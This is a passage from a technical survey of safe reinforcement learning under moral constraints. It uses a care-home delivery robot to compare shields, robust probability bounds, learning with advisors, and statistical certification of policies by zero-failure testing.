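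The optimality theorem guarantees that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. If β is slightly too high, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as β approaches its true value, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. The care home satisfies this condition when p = 0.01, but not when p equals the minimum risk, 0.001/0.501. In that case, any overestimate of β would make the limit look unattainable.

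Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in six environments, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

| Environment | Constraint | States | Limit p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download rate at most 20 times in 40 steps | 462 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, two versions | Avoid bombs on a slippery grid | 81 and 900 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | Avoid lava on a slippery grid | 400 each | 0.01 |
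| Pac-Man | Avoid the ghost | More than 100,000 | 0.01 |

For Pac-Man, they calculated β on a safety abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only what matters to the constraint. It leaves out the coins, which affect the reward but not the ghost. Otherwise, every combination of remaining coins would count as a separate state.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the grid worlds, it also reached a reward of about 1, the highest possible. It learned more slowly than unshielded PPO, especially in the bridge crossings, where the quickest route runs too close to the lava and the agent had to find a way round. Two common methods for constrained learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraints, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the transition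 probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two had to learn about safety by trial and error.

An agent that is safe during training can still commit violations, because the limit applies to each episode separately. The bridge agents trained for 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, which makes at least 333 episodes. With a limit of 1% per episode, three or more falls into the lava could be expected during training. A care home that trained its robot on real residents would have to include the training deliveries when calculating the expected number of violations.

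### Should a moral limit permit a 3% risk?

With p = 0.01, the shield permits the robot to take a known 3% risk on 28.6% of its deliveries, even though a safer route is available.

The argument for permitting this is that every resident faces the same 1% risk before the random choice, and if the home was right to accept 1%, it shouldn't matter how the robot arrives at that figure. But the choice has been made by the time the robot sets off, and the resident at the end of the corridor then faces a 3% risk, which caution on other nights does not reduce. Similarly, nobody would excuse a nurse for walking straight in at two doors out of seven on the grounds that the nurse had knocked at the other five.

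*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) excludes random choices from its planning method, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. In the care home, excluding them would change little. The policy "cautious twice, then direct" involves no random choice and scores only 0.03 points less, but it takes the 3% risk on a quarter of deliveries. It also treats residents worse the longer they have been waiting.

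A 1% limit can mean two things. The home may tolerate up to 1% because it can't eliminate the risk, or it may be willing to accept a 1% risk in exchange for faster deliveries. A shield that maximises reward within the limit implements the second meaning, because it lets the robot take more risk, up to the limit, whenever that makes deliveries faster. For privacy, the first meaning seems more plausible. The robot should then rank safety above speed, as Neufeld's agent does, and the home should use p to decide whether to use the robot at all.

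A home that wants something in between could also cap the risk of each action. A cap of 1% would rule out the direct route and leave the cautious one. But in other environments, such a cap could forbid every available action even when some policy meets the overall limit.

### The price of a moral principle

The choice between these rules depends partly on how much reward is lost under each one. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) calls this loss the "price of morality" and defines it as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best unrestricted policy and the value of the best moral one. In the care home, it is 0.51 points for the 1% limit and 0.72 points for always going cautiously. Giving up the 3% gambles would therefore lose a further 0.21 points per delivery, but would cut the expected intrusions in 1,000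 deliveries from ten to two. That seems well worth it, although the points measure only what the designer chose to reward.

Svegliato and colleagues represent morality as a test, ρ(π), that a whole policy π either passes or fails. The planner then finds the policy with the highest value among those that pass. They give three examples of such tests, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

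- Divine command theory forbids certain states, and a policy passes only if its actions have no chance of leading to one.
- The theory of prima facie duties assigns a penalty to each neglected duty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- Virtue ethics permits only actions that match the example of a moral exemplar.

In the care home, no delivery policy can pass the first test. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications. The duty test limits expected cost, and with a tolerance of 0.01 it permits the same risky actions as the shield. The virtue test depends on the exemplar. If the exemplar is a nurse who always takes the cautious route, the robot must too, whatever the probabilities.

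The planner solves the problem by linear programming. Its variables are μ(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Without discounting, the care-home problem is to maximise 8.7μ_direct + 4μ_cautious, subject to

μ_direct + 0.501μ_cautious = 1 and 0.03μ_direct + 0.001μ_cautious ≤ 0.01.

The equation ensures that the robot keeps trying until the episode ends, and the inequality is the moral constraint. The solution is 0.286 direct attempts and 1.426 cautious ones per delivery, so the robot goes direct on one attempt in six. This policy has the same average score and the same risk as going direct on the first attempt 28.6% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose value iteration instead because linear programming becomes slow for large models.

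Svegliato and colleagues also asked planning and robotics experts to build systems that met a set of moral requirements. The experts made fewer errors and needed less time with this method than when they changed the decision-making model directly. This is a practical reason to keep the moral constraint separate from the reward, since a guarantee is of little use if the developer has encoded the wrong rule.

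### When the model turns out to be wrong

All these calculations assume that the table of probabilities is correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) added a check on this assumption while the agent is running. The method starts with a model of the physical system in differential equations and a computer-checked proof that certain control actions keep it safe. Software derives two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the system then moved as the equations predict. For example, if a car coasts at speed v for time t, its new position must be the old one plus v × t.

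As long as the model is accurate, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it then never reaches an unsafe state, even while learning. They can give this hard guarantee because their model bounds what the car can do.

The method was tested on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, each learned policy was run from 12,848 starting positions. An ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them, and the monitored learner from none. But the monitored learner lost the car in front from 12,375 positions and followed it properly from only 473. The ordinary learner followed the car properly from 72, so the monitors helped, but neither agent had learned the task well.

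When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer applies and the actions it recommends may be no safer than the rest. In one experiment, a disturbance shifted the distance between the cars with 5% probability. The monitored learner crashed from between three and seven starting positions, depending on how long it had trained, while the ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,000. In another version, the agent tries to return to conditions that the model describes. With the disturbance at 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34, a small gain in experiments that Fulton and Platzer call preliminary.

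Lifting all restrictions may make sense for a car at speed, which has no neutral action to fall back on, but it would be a poor rule for a robot outside a bedroom, which can stop and call a member of staff. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that shields use a similar fallback, such as braking or landing, when the system enters a state from which it can no longer guarantee safety. Another possibility is to start with several candidate models. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2019 extension by Fulton and Platzer that remains provably safe if at least one of them is correct throughout.

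A model monitor works best when the model rules something out, because a single observation can then prove the model wrong. For example, if the robot's wheels turn and it doesn't move, the monitor can detect this at once. A wrong probability is much harder to detect, because an intrusion on the cautious route is possible whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%. The home would need records of many trips to tell which figure is right.

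## Estimating unknown dynamics without breaking the constraint

A care home that has only a record of past trips can still use a shield, but the shield has to allow for errors in the transition probabilities estimated from that record. The usual method replaces each estimate with a range that very probably contains the true value. The shield then permits only behaviour that satisfies the constraint for every value in the ranges. This gives a guarantee from finite data, though it may forbid actions that are safe. Collecting the data is the harder problem, since the robot learns what an action does by taking it.

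### From counts to a worst case

Suppose the robot has taken an action N times in some state, and n of these attempts led to a particular next state. The natural estimate of that transition's probability is n/N. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within

√( ln(2/τ) / (2N) )

of this estimate with confidence 1 − τ. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For an outcome that never occurred, its upper end is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), or 1 − τ^(1/N) if only the upper end matters. The one-sided formula gives the earlier bound of 0.0295 for 100 clean trips.

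The choice between the Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding bounds matters a great deal when violations are rare. After 1,000 attempts without an intrusion, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.003 with Clopper-Pearson and 0.039 with Hoeffding. A bound of 0.005 requires about 600 such attempts with Clopper-Pearson and about 60,000 with Hoeffding. Hoeffding is very loose for probabilities near zero because its width must also be enough for a probability of one half, where results vary most.

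The guarantee holds only if the ranges for all the model's transitions are right at once. The standard solution is to divide δ among them. With ψ transitions, each range is allowed a τ = δ/ψ chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. A grid with 225 cells and five actions has up to 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 transitions, so τ is about two in ten million when δ = 0.05. The number of samples grows only with ln(2/τ), so each range needs only about 4.4 times as many samples as it would if it had all of δ.

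An MDP with ranges in place of exact probabilities is a kind of robust MDP. The designer computes the lowest achievable risk β much as before, but assumes that an opponent picks the probabilities:

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over permitted probabilities P of Σ P(s′) × β(s′) ].

The inner maximum is easy to find. The opponent assigns every next state the lower end of its probability range, then adds the remaining probability to the riskiest states first, up to the upper end of each state's range.

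### When the robot may move

Return to the corridor, and suppose for simplicity that the home knows that a cautious attempt leaves the robot there with probability 0.499. If u is the upper bound on the chance of an intrusion per attempt, the worst-case risk per delivery is u/0.501. At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Cautious attempts without an intrusion | Upper bound per attempt | Worst-case risk per delivery |
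|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.059 |
| 300 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| 597 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.006 |

With a limit of p = 0.01 and no data on the direct route, the shield permits no action after 100 attempts but lets the robot go cautiously after 1,000. It blocks the robot for the first 596 attempts, even though the true risk throughout is just under 0.002, about a fifth of the limit.

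A clean record isn't guaranteed either. At the true rate of one intrusion per 1,000 attempts, 37% of homes would record none in their first 1,000, another 37% would record one, and 26% would record two or more. One intrusion raises the worst case to about 0.0095, which is still within the limit. Two raise it to 0.0125, which is over the limit, so the home has to collect more data. If the home must also estimate the chance of staying in the corridor, and splits δ equally between the two bounds, the worst case after 1,000 clean attempts is about 0.008 instead of 0.006.

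The direct route has no record, so its worst-case risk is 1. A shield with a risk budget can still permit it occasionally. After 1,000 clean cautious attempts, the robot has 0.004 of its risk budget left, so it may take the direct route on about one delivery in 247. Collecting 100 direct trips this way would take roughly 25,000 deliveries, but these trips would stay within the 1% limit even if every one ended in an intrusion.

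The home has to collect data from the first 597 attempts before the shield permits anything. During these attempts, a member of staff might stay beside the robot to stop it at the bedroom door and record a near miss. Without such help, no guarantee covers these attempts.

### Transitions nobody has seen

No amount of data can prove that a transition doesn't exist. A thousand attempts without an intrusion are still consistent with an intrusion probability of 0.003, and a million with 0.000003. In the corridor this matters little, because the episode soon ends. But suppose the robot spends its nights in a dock next to a bedroom it must never enter. If each step might carry even a tiny risk of entering, the worst-case risk over unlimited steps is 1.

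The robust method is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues that "never" is not PAC-learnable. Their theorem rules out an algorithm that always returns a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance, while a robust shield guarantees only that its bound is true with the stated confidence. The bound may be 1, in which case the shield permits nothing. If the rule instead covers H steps, the worst-case probability of a violation in the dock is at most about 3H/N after N clean steps, which falls to 1% at the 300 × H samples calculated earlier.

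The earlier remedy, assuming a minimum probability p_min for every transition, also lets us rule out unseen transitions. In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all observed next states. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other transition is possible.

This test can require a very large number of samples. With p_min = 0.001 and a single observed outcome, about 3,700 samples are enough at 95% confidence. With two equally common outcomes, the lower ends add up to 0.999 only after about 3.8 million samples, because each includes its own margin of error. A direct calculation requires only 2,995 samples, because a transition with probability 0.001 or more has less than a 5% chance of staying unseen through that many attempts, however the other outcomes are split.

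### Building the shield from existing data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine these ranges with the risk budget from their earlier shield. The robot again assigns a budget to every state it might reach next, but the average of those budgets must now stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in the ranges. They prove that any policy the shield accepts stays within the limit in every environment consistent with the ranges. The real environment is one of these with confidence 1 − δ, so the limit holds with the same confidence during and after learning.

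They also prove a converse, that if the designer computes β exactly, the shield accepts every policy that is safe throughout the ranges. The remaining loss of reward comes from rejecting policies that are safe in the real environment but not in the worst case, and it shrinks to zero as the ranges narrow. Their bound on this loss is much less useful than the safety theorem. When rewards are not discounted, the bound includes an upper limit on how long an episode can take to settle. The general formula for that limit gives a value above 10^360 for a 225-state grid whose rarest transition has a probability of 0.025. A designer who knows that episodes are short can use a smaller figure.

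The experiments covered six environments:

| Environment | Rule | States in the safety model | Required probability of keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download rate at most 50 times in 100 steps | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, second version | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | Avoid bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
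| Colour bomb grid, second version | After touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for another | 4,950 | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | Avoid the ghost | 4,624 | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Avoid the ghost | 4,624 | 0.5 |

The medic rule resembles the contrary-to-duty obligations that Neufeld's penalties could not express. A care home could write "if the robot enters by mistake, it must leave within ten steps" in the same form.

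A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the overall confidence level was 95%. The robust shields met the required probability wherever they could be built. With few samples, a shield sometimes could not be built, as in slippery Pac-Man, because the probability ranges were too wide for any policy to qualify. With more samples, the reward rose towards that of a shield built from the exact probabilities.

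A shield that treated the estimates as exact often earned good rewards but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples. For example, if the care home logs 20 direct trips, there is a 54% chance that none involves an intrusion. The estimated risk is then zero, so the shield lets the robot go direct every time, even though the true risk is 3%.

These experiments provide little evidence about strict moral limits. Four of the six environments allow a violation in half of all episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also measured safety on only 15 test episodes for each of three runs. Even if all 45 episodes were free of violations, they would only show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 6.4%, so the evidence for meeting a 1% limit has to come from the proof.

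The proof depends on where the samples came from. At 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the 225-cell grid needs 22.5 million simulated moves, many of them next to bombs. These moves are harmless in a simulator, but the ranges estimated from them describe the simulator. If simulated residents close their doors more often than real ones do, the theorem does not bound intrusions in the real home.

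### Learning the dynamics on the job

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent collect its own data while it learns its task. Their method needs no earlier records, but it needs the set of possible transitions. It counts transitions as the agent acts, and after every 1,000 episodes it updates the estimates and computes a new shield. With the standard settings, the shield permits an action if the agent could still avoid a violation over the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest.

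Like the step-by-step shields described earlier, this one doesn't track past risks, so it doesn't limit the total risk over an episode. It also places no limit on the fallback's risk. Before the first update, the shields that assume the worst case use the fallback most of the time, because without data every action looks dangerous.

The agent also deliberately ignores the shield on 5% of steps, choosing at random among all actions, including those the shield would block. Brorholt and colleagues do this because a cautious shield blocks untried actions as well as those known to be risky, which keeps the agent from learning whether the untried ones are safe. In two of the five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield never found the better routes.

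In the care home, this exploration would be tolerable. A robot that is otherwise cautious would go direct on 2.5% of its attempts, raising its risk per delivery from 0.2% to about 0.34%. The same exploration rate would be far worse if one of the five available actions always caused a violation. The agent would take that action on 1% of steps, and over 100 steps it would have a 63% chance of taking it at least once.

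Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. With the standard settings, the final policies still produced unsafe episodes in four of the five environments:

| Environment | Danger | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Coming too close to another plane | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Falling into a hole | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Slipping on the more rewarding of two roads | 0% |
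| Gravity | Crashing into a gravity well | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the rates were 40.1% at the crossroads and 99.2% in the gravity environment, so the method prevented a lot of harm. But in the aircraft environment, the rate exceeded the 5% threshold even with the shield. The shield there mostly used its fallback because the other plane moves at random and the agent needs more data to predict it. Updating the shield more often, every 250 episodes, raised the aircraft rate to 12.9%.

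The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. At the crossroads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, none were. In the gravity environment, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a lookahead of six steps to 1.5% with 200. A moral limit meant to cover a whole shift therefore needs a shield that looks ahead to the end of the shift.

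Of the methods for estimating probabilities that Brorholt and colleagues tested, only the one based on Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee from finite data. The standard settings use another method, whose ranges narrow faster. Even with the Hoeffding version, the risk of error can add up as the shield is updated. That version used δ = 0.1, and a run of 10,000 episodes with an update every 1,000 produces nine shields based on data. If each has a 10% chance of using a false range, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 90%. A designer can avoid this by dividing δ among the updates as well as the transitions, which again adds only a logarithmic factor.

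Pessimism also doesn't always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, the agent first found a mediocre route and gathered data on it. The cautious shield then kept it on that route, because less familiar routes had wider ranges and therefore looked worse. A care-home robot with a lot of data on one slightly risky route could get stuck in the same way, even if a better one were available.

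### Small violations or none

The theory of constrained MDPs includes bounds that apply during learning. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) compares ten algorithms that learn by acting in an unknown environment. For some of these algorithms, the table shows how fast the total reward lost relative to the best permitted policy and the total amount by which the agent's policies exceed the limit can grow over K episodes. It shows only the dependence on K, without logarithmic factors.

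| Algorithm | Reward lost | Excess over the limit | Can later caution cancel an excess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | √K | No |
| OptPress-LP and DOPE | √K | 0 | No |
| OptPress-PrimalDual | √K | Constant | Yes |
| Triple-Q | K^0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | K^0.86 | K^0.86 | No |

The last column matters for a moral constraint. Suppose the limit is 1% per delivery, and the robot follows the direct policy on 28.6% of nights and the cautious one on the rest. A direct night exceeds the limit by two percentage points, and a cautious night falls 0.8 points below it. Over 1,000 deliveries, the total excess is zero if cautious nights may offset direct ones, and 5.7 expected intrusions if they may not.

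An excess of zero doesn't mean zero intrusions, only that, with high confidence, the robot's policy stays within the permitted risk.

Keeping within the limit from the start also requires more knowledge. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, work of this kind may assume that the agent begins with a policy known to be safe and returns to its starting state after each episode. The agent can then follow the safe policy until it has learned enough to trust another one. In the care home, the cautious route could be that safe policy, but the home would first have to establish that the route is safe, which took 597 clean attempts in the earlier calculation.

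The safe policy's risk also has to be strictly below the limit. For OptPress-LP and DOPE, the bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between them. The cautious robot's risk is just under 0.002, so the gap is about 0.008 with a limit of 0.01 and about 0.0005 with a limit of 0.0025. The stricter limit makes the bound about 16 times larger because the robot can take much less extra risk while it learns.

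If small violations are acceptable, a PAC guarantee for the final policy requires fewer samples. For the Online-CRL algorithm, the sufficient number of samples grows as S²AH²/ε², and the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. A home that wants a true limit of 1% can run the algorithm with a stated limit of 1% − ε, if some policy meets that stricter limit. But the guarantee doesn't limit the robot's behaviour while it learns.

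Kitamura and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC. With probability 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by more than ε stays below a polynomial bound, for every ε at once. The violations therefore shrink toward zero, whereas an ordinary PAC algorithm may keep making errors of size ε indefinitely. In a small test, their algorithm converged to the best policy while the others failed to converge. However, the proven bound is far too large to use in planning because it grows as H^25/ε^7, so doubling the horizon H multiplies it by more than 33 million.

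### Mistakes that can't be undone

All these results give either a count of the bad episodes or a limit on their average risk. A count is useful if the home can apologise and carry on after an intrusion, but much less useful if the robot startles a frail resident, who falls and never walks again.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why ordinary learning theory cannot handle such cases. Its example uses two environments that, like the two homes with the brake settings, differ only in which of two actions is right. The right action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the wrong one leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. An agent without prior knowledge can find out which action is right only by trying one, and in at least one environment its first try has at least a 50% chance of ending in the trap. More time doesn't help, because the loss grows with the time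 available.

Many theorems avoid this problem through their assumptions. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Others assume that the agent is reset after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as performing perfectly because nothing it could do would make any difference.

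Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weak standard can be dangerous. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. They assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under these conditions, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

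The proof relies on environments that the agent can never rule out. If the agent tries some plan exactly 50 times and then gives up on it, there is still a possible environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up. By the same reasoning, it tries every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has at least some fixed positive chance of causing a disaster each time, the disaster eventually happens.

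This result doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it might be long after the robot has gone out of service. It also doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to miss an opportunity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn a certain reward of 0.5 per step, or try an action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. After the action has failed at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent has a good reason to stop exploring and does so, though it may be wrong about the action.

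For a moral constraint, the designer may want the theorem's second outcome. For example, the event might be the robot forcing open a bedroom door. If the robot has no arm, or a shield always blocks the action, the event is inaccessible and the theorem holds without anyone being harmed. The danger arises when the action is available to an agent that has to try everything.

In a post called *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen makes a related point about agents that learn human values from observation. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince such an agent that people were better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny but positive chance of producing that sequence. So nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen thinks safety in the limit is still possible, because genuine observations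 should outweigh the random errors in the long run.

The argument rules out only p = 0. Cohen would accept the risk from cosmic rays, and a bound of one in a trillion over a finite lifetime would be worth having. A commenter on the post raises this objection to its title and suggests that a PAC bound should be possible, at least in MDPs. Safety in the limit is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it allows an agent to do any amount of harm along the way.

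*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) bases its method on how people learn dangerous skills. A trainee helicopter pilot lifts off by a few centimetres, lands, and tries again for slightly longer. The agent likewise stays in a region where it expects to be safe, and that region grows as its estimates improve. It needs some knowledge of its own movements to start with, and the method's guarantees are again asymptotic.

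### Asking for help

The other approach is to let the agent ask someone who already knows what is safe. In Kosoy's method, the agent can either act or delegate the step to an advisor, and it learns from what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap and must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best action, but it doesn't otherwise have to be good at the task.

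The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's habits. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans the best course of action as if that hypothesis were true. It takes each planned action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable so that they can't make it delegate forever.

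Both the loss and the number of requests have proven bounds. If the period that matters to the agent becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth, and the typical number of requests grows only tenfold. Despite these bounds, misleading data can cause the agent to drop the true hypothesis, after which it may walk into a trap. The bound on loss includes this risk, which is larger when the list of hypotheses is longer.

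A nurse could advise the care-home robot, but two of the theorem's assumptions fit this case badly. The first is that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake, which a nurse might. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy describes a later version that allows the advisor a small chance of error. The second is that a trap is defined by lost reward. If intrusions don't reduce the reward, they aren't traps, however much the resident minds them. A nurse who takes the direct route once a month is then an acceptable advisor, and the robot may conclude that it can take that route every night. Tenenbaum's lift operator makes the same mistake by turning an occasional risk into a routine. Kosoy suggests limiting how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's. This would help prevent the mistake because the limit takes account of how often the advisor does something.

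Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it can handle any computable environment, but its guarantee has no finite-time bound. Its safety also depends on choosing a mentor who won't cause the disaster in question.

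Kosoy's bound requires a finite number of states, but a real robot never sees exactly the same state twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the guarantee to infinitely many states by assuming that advice carries over between similar ones. If the agent in state s copies the action the mentor recommends in state s′, the paper assumes that the change in risk, compared with what the mentor would have done in s, is at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. The agent asks for help when no relevant earlier answer is close enough, and it also occasionally asks at random.

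The paper's main theorem covers T steps without resets, in states described by n numbers. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then goes their own way, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for making the best of it. Under standard learning assumptions, both the total loss and the number of requests grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

As T grows, both therefore shrink toward zero as a share of the total, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, though this can take a very long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32,000 requests in a million steps when n = 1, or 3% of all steps. When n = 10, it makes about 530,000, which is more than half of all steps.

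The bound on the chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided falls even more slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1, cutting the bound to a tenth takes a period 10,000 times as long, and with n = 10, halving it takes a period about four million times as long. The bound falls only because an agent that expects to run for longer sets a stricter standard of similarity and asks more questions.

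The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. With a flawed measure, a robot might treat a bedroom at noon and at midnight as nearly identical because the furniture hasn't moved, and apply the noon answer at midnight without asking. The paper compares this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. It suggests giving the agent initial data, which would let it ask many fewer questions. For the care home, that could be the record of supervised trips it already needs for its shield.

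## Certifying a finished policy by testing it

A care home can also certify a robot without a model of the environment, by fixing the policy, running it many times and counting the intrusions. Staff can supervise these runs as before, counting each time they have to stop the robot as an intrusion.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a policy breaks the constraint with an unknown probability q in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of N clean runs is (1 − q)^N. If q is above p, that chance is below (1 − p)^N. A home that accepts the claim "q is at most p" only after N clean runs therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, provided that (1 − p)^N ≤ δ. Solving for p gives the one-sided bound already used for logs of clean trips:

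p = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

| Violation bound p | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/N, which doctors know as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a trial reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. If care-home staff notice only half of all intrusions, 299 deliveries with no reported intrusion support a bound of 2% rather than 1%.

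A safe robot can easily fail such a test. The cautious robot intrudes in just under 0.2% of deliveries, well within a limit of 1%, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 299 deliveries without an intrusion. The home can improve its chances by allowing a few intrusions in a longer test, if it fixes both numbers in advance:

| Intrusions allowed | Deliveries in the test | Chance that the cautious robot passes |
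|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

A limit close to the true risk is much harder to certify. With a limit of 0.25%, the zero-failure test takes 1,197 deliveries, and the cautious robot passes it only 9% of the time.

The size of the building doesn't appear in any of these calculations. A delivery may pass through thousands of states, but the test records only whether the robot intruded, so the calculations treat each delivery as a yes-or-no trial with the same unknown probability of intrusion. Estimating the dynamics of a 225-cell grid took 22.5 million simulated moves in the earlier example because those estimates had to cover any policy the agent might choose later, whereas a test covers only one.

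A test result covers only the distribution of situations in which the runs took place. It also doesn't apply to a retrained policy, even if that policy behaves differently in only one situation. Very small bounds on the probability of a violation take a long time to establish. A fleet of 100 robots, each making 1,000 deliveries a year, would need 30 years without a software update to complete three million runs.

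### Algorithms that may return no solution

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), the test is part of the learning algorithm. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is zero or less when a policy is acceptable, and a value for δ. In the care home, g could be the probability of an intrusion minus 0.01. A "Seldonian" algorithm, whose name comes from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, has to satisfy

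Pr[ g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm usually splits the data in two. It chooses a candidate policy with the first part, then uses the second to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". That result counts as acceptable, and the home keeps its old arrangements. An example in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of this work, uses 20% of the data to choose the candidate and 80% to test it.

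The researchers describe two applications on their website, UMass' *AI Safety*. In the first, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from entrance exams. Three standard algorithms favoured men over women by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 points, at 95% confidence, and always found a solution. In the second, a medical researcher marks the blood-sugar records that contain dangerously low levels, and the algorithm adjusts an insulin pump without making such episodes more frequent. The user has to recognise the harm but doesn't need to know which settings cause it. This second guarantee is relative, so a care home that used it would know only that the new robot probably intrudes no more often than the old one.

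Seldonian algorithms with exact guarantees, based on Hoeffding's inequality, tend to need too much data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* therefore favors "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use Student's t-test and so assume that the data's average is normally distributed. The t-test fails on the earlier log of 20 direct trips without an intrusion, because the average and standard deviation are both zero. Its upper bound is then zero too, and the algorithm would certify the direct route for any limit, even though the zero-failure bound for the same log is 14%.

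When there is too little data to find a solution, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* rejects falling back on an algorithm without guarantees. It mentions a weaker standard, which is met if the available data can't be used to show negligence. This standard would protect the home from negligence claims better than it would protect residents from intrusions. A robot that intruded on three of 100 deliveries would meet the standard for a 1% limit, because a robot with a true risk of exactly 1% would intrude three or more times in 8% of such tests.

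### Moving away from a tested policy

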